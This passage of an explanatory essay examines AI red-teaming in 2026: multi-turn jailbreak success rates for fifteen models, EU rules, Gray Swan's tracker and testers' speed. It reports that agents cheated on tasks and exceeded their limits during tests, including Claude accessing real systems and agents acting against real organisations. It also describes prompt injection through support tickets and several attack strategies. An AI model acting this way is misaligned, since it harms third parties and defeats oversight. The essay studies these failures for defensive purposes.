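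The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Conley and Chang report that from December 2027, Article 15 will require robustness and cybersecurity testing for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. They criticize it too for lacking detail, and it doesn't specify whether tests should be single-turn or multi-turn. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. A retailer's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and the duties in Article 55 fall on the developer of the underlying model, so the retailer's tests would be largely voluntary under the Act.

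## Fifteen closed models in 2026 and whether outside testers can keep up

NIST lets testers choose between single prompts and longer conversations, and that choice can change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang, two Cisco researchers, showed this in May 2026 with fifteen closed models, which customers can use over the internet but cannot download. Karbasi is not an author of the study.

### Single prompts and sustained attacks

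Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, or 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, 2.19 to 64.91 percent of the single prompts succeeded, as did 7.89 to 88.30 percent of the multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success rate, per prompt | Multi-turn success rate, per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
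| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 had almost the same failure rate as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but more than twice the rate under multi-turn attack. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of the fifteen models.

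All three Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts. This is odd, because an attacker who can hold a conversation could also send the single prompt. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests. The weakest areas on single prompts were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder and branded content. The gap between a model's two rates therefore reflects both the attacker's persistence and the differences between the requests. To measure the effect of persistence alone, a tester would have to use the same requests in both tests.

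The multi-turn rates are also calculated per attack rather than per conversation, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11 percent per attack could mean that about 11 to 54 percent of conversations included a successful attack, depending on how the successes were spread across conversations.

Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn rate by 44.83 percentage points. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could unknowingly make its product much easier to attack. Conley and Chang want developers to disclose such effects, and testers should also state the settings they used.

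They also propose three practices for each new model. Two are the release thresholds of 3 and 15 points, and the third is to publish the success rate for each type of multi-turn strategy. Of the five strategies they analysed, role-play succeeded most often, in 29.89 percent of attacks across all models. Crescendo, in which the attacker escalates gradually, succeeded least often, in 20.04 percent. Publishing these rates would help a buyer whose product is especially exposed to one strategy, but the tests would need to be bigger. Each model faced about 90 attacks per strategy, so a measured rate of 12 percent has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

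The 15-point rule gives strange results on the study's own data. It sends Nova 2 Lite to manual review because the model's two rates are far apart, but it passes all five Claude models even though their multi-turn rates were higher.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters used in finished products, so a product may resist attacks better than the model inside it. They deliberately included prompts with a high success rate, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users see harmful replies. The study also covers a single point in time.

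### Whether more capable models are easier to break

In the 2023 Tree of Attacks paper, Karbasi and his co-authors claimed that more capable models are easier to break. They based this on their method doing far better against GPT-4 than against the much smaller Llama 2 chat model.

The 2026 results fit this claim in one model family. GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn rate of 24.68 percent, about twice the rates of its smaller versions, Mini (12.18 percent) and Nano (12.61 percent). The difference is probably real, even allowing that attacks within one conversation are not independent.

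Other comparisons show that the 2023 claim does not hold as a general rule. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large Claude Opus 4.5 had similar multi-turn rates, at 13.53 and 11.16 percent. Reasoning generally makes a model more capable, yet it made Grok harder to break. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were both their developers' flagship models in late 2025, but their multi-turn rates differed by 62 percentage points. A developer's safety work appears to matter much more than its model's capability.

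There is better evidence that newer models resist single-prompt attacks more often, though it comes from only two developers. The success rate of these attacks fell from 4.74 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 2.74 percent with GPT-5.4, and from 63.61 percent with Amazon's Nova Lite to 34.05 percent with Nova 2 Lite. Amazon's newer model also did better under sustained attack, but OpenAI's did not. None of the fifteen models withstood every sustained attack.

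The Tree of Attacks results come from a different attack and count harmful requests, so comparing these rates with them doesn't show how much models have improved since 2023.

### Why testers fall behind

Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Cisco estimates that one manual test takes 7 to 15 weeks, so a team that started testing the first of those models when it came out might still have been working on it when the fourth was released. Less than six months after Conley and Chang published their study, none of its fifteen models was among the top three on Artificial Analysis' index.

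Results for one model may also be a poor guide to the next. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated 12 November, cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days later, cheated in 8.0 percent. Neon also has four effort levels, which control how much work it puts into an answer, and after the Grok result a careful tester would want to check each level separately.

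Agents take even more work to test because they can use tools, read outside documents and keep information between sessions. In a post on its Agent Validation tool, Cisco says an attacker can hide instructions in a support ticket or another document the agent will read. The agent might then change a policy file, and the change would remain in the next session. A tester who reads only the chat would see nothing wrong. Companies also connect their agents to different tools and data, so a test of the underlying model cannot cover every setup.

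Testing AI agents can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026).

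Outside testers have had similar accidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one in its *Incident Report*. It gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters for a cybersecurity test, and the agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

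In four other incidents, Claude gained access to real companies' systems during tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a fault in the partner's set-up left the connection live. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these incidents were to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of them, and Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million.

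A jailbreak test that only collects text replies carries little of this risk. The danger comes from tests that give a model tools and a network connection, often with its safeguards off. Containing and carefully monitoring those tests takes time, so the systems that most need frequent testing are the hardest to test quickly.

### How testers have sped up

Automated tests are far quicker than manual ones. Chang and Varakantam say Cisco's standard tests cover thousands of combinations of attack and content in minutes. Even if a person then spends several days checking the results, a company could test every model Google released in those seven weeks.

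Testers can also add new attacks quickly. Cisco gives the example of the Sandwich Attack, which mixes several languages in one prompt. Within three days of the attack's publication, Cisco had added examples of it to its tests and updated its guardrails to detect them. Two weeks later, it used the attack to test a customer's models.

Cisco chose this single case itself, so it doesn't show how long the company usually takes. It also concerns an attack that researchers had already published. Cisco acknowledges that it cannot predict which attacks criminals will use, and ranks new ones by factors such as how practical they are. Cisco researchers also acknowledge in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) that no known approach can prevent novel attacks. Quick updates shorten how long a known attack works but don't affect an attacker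 with an unpublished method.

### Claude Mythos as the attacker

In November 2026 Cisco announced that Claude Mythos would strengthen the part of its red-teaming product that designs attacks for a customer's own system. The customer sets the target and the goal, and Cisco's software directs Mythos within those limits. Mythos can attack only systems that the customer has permission to test, and Cisco records who is responsible. Narcisi, reporting on the announcement, describes the feature as "coming soon for select enterprises", so few customers can have used it yet.

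Sabbaghi, Karbasi and their colleagues found that the same method can work far more often with a stronger attacker, which is a good reason to want one. The restrictions are also sensible, because Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the AISI incident.

The arrangement also makes Cisco depend on a company whose models it tests. Five of the fifteen models in the May study were Anthropic's. Anthropic could raise the price of Mythos, limit what it will do or withdraw it, and Cisco may be reluctant to publish results that embarrass an important supplier. A Claude model might also share blind spots with the Claude models it attacks, or it might be unusually good at finding their weaknesses. Cisco could find out by running the same tests with attacking models from several developers and publishing the results for each.

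Cisco also partners with OpenAI. Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) mentions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in late November Cisco (2026) announced a joint open-source security project with OpenAI. None of this shows that Cisco has softened a result, and its May study reported weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But external testing is more convincing when the tester doesn't need the developer's goodwill.

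### A public record of repeated tests

Gray Swan, a security start-up, provides the best evidence that outsiders can keep up. Its tracker launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports for 78 models, and the company runs its tests on each new release. By 2 December it had results for Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had been released about two weeks earlier.

For requests about chemical weapons, Gray Swan put the chance of a successful jailbreak in one attempt at 5.7 percent for Neon and 1.4 percent for Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2 and 2.9 percent. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra above Neon for capability, so the more capable model was again harder to break.

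The attacks come partly from public contests. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, which suggests that jailbreaking now takes some skill or patience. Against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts, which software can make very quickly.

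Coverage is uneven, though. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for chemical and biological misuse but only 20 for cheating, and it lists 16 results for Astra and 8 for Neon. It also keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

### What Sec-ACE measures

By contrast, Sec-ACE, the benchmark by Yang and Karbasi, is open. It tests whether AI agents can solve hacking puzzles, break into vulnerable practice systems, investigate intrusions and repair flawed code. The public leaderboard covers 28 models, none of which solved more than 79 percent of the hacking puzzles.

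A high attack success rate in a jailbreak test is a bad result for the model's developer. A high Sec-ACE score shows skill, which is useful to a company that wants an AI agent to defend its network but could also help a criminal. To judge that risk, a tester needs both measurements, because a skilled model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a skilled model that reliably refuses to attack or an unskilled one that agrees to everything.

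Ten of the 28 models have no scores for offensive tasks, in eight cases because the provider refused such tasks or does not serve the model. The ten include seven of the eight models with the best defence scores, so the offensive rankings may omit some of the most skilled models. Refusing may be what the safeguard is meant to do, but it prevents outside testers from measuring what a jailbroken version could do.

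Developers can solve this by giving trusted testers access with fewer restrictions, as AISI had, but the developers then decide who qualifies. Faster software does not help testers who cannot get access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

### Security theatre and narrow tests

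Some critics doubt that red teaming reduces risk, even when testers keep up. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared red-teaming exercises and found little agreement on what to test, who should do it or what to do afterwards. It warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer.

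Routine testing addresses part of this criticism. When Gray Swan runs the same benchmark on dozens of models, a developer cannot choose an easy test for its own model, and buyers can see whether a new release is worse than the last. But neither Gray Swan nor Cisco can make a developer fix anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out with a weakness that was already public, and more frequent tests would only have confirmed it. A company can show that its own testing isn't theatre by publishing what it did about the results, including any release it delayed.

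*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) instead criticizes testers for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting the people and systems around it. Cisco's Agent Validation partly addresses this. It attacks an agent through its tools and documents, and checks what the agent did rather than relying on the agent's own account. Cisco says the results do not certify an agent as safe.

Such a test still leaves out the people who use the agent. Suppose a retailer's staff must approve each refund that its support assistant proposes, but they approve every one without reading it. The assistant could pass every jailbreak test and still give away money by mistake. Testers would have to watch how the staff work to find that problem.

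Claude also misbehaved on real websites without anyone attacking it. The cases Anthropic described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms, so a jailbreak test would probably have missed them. Anthropic thought it might have avoided some of them by stating clearly which websites Claude could use and what Claude could do there.
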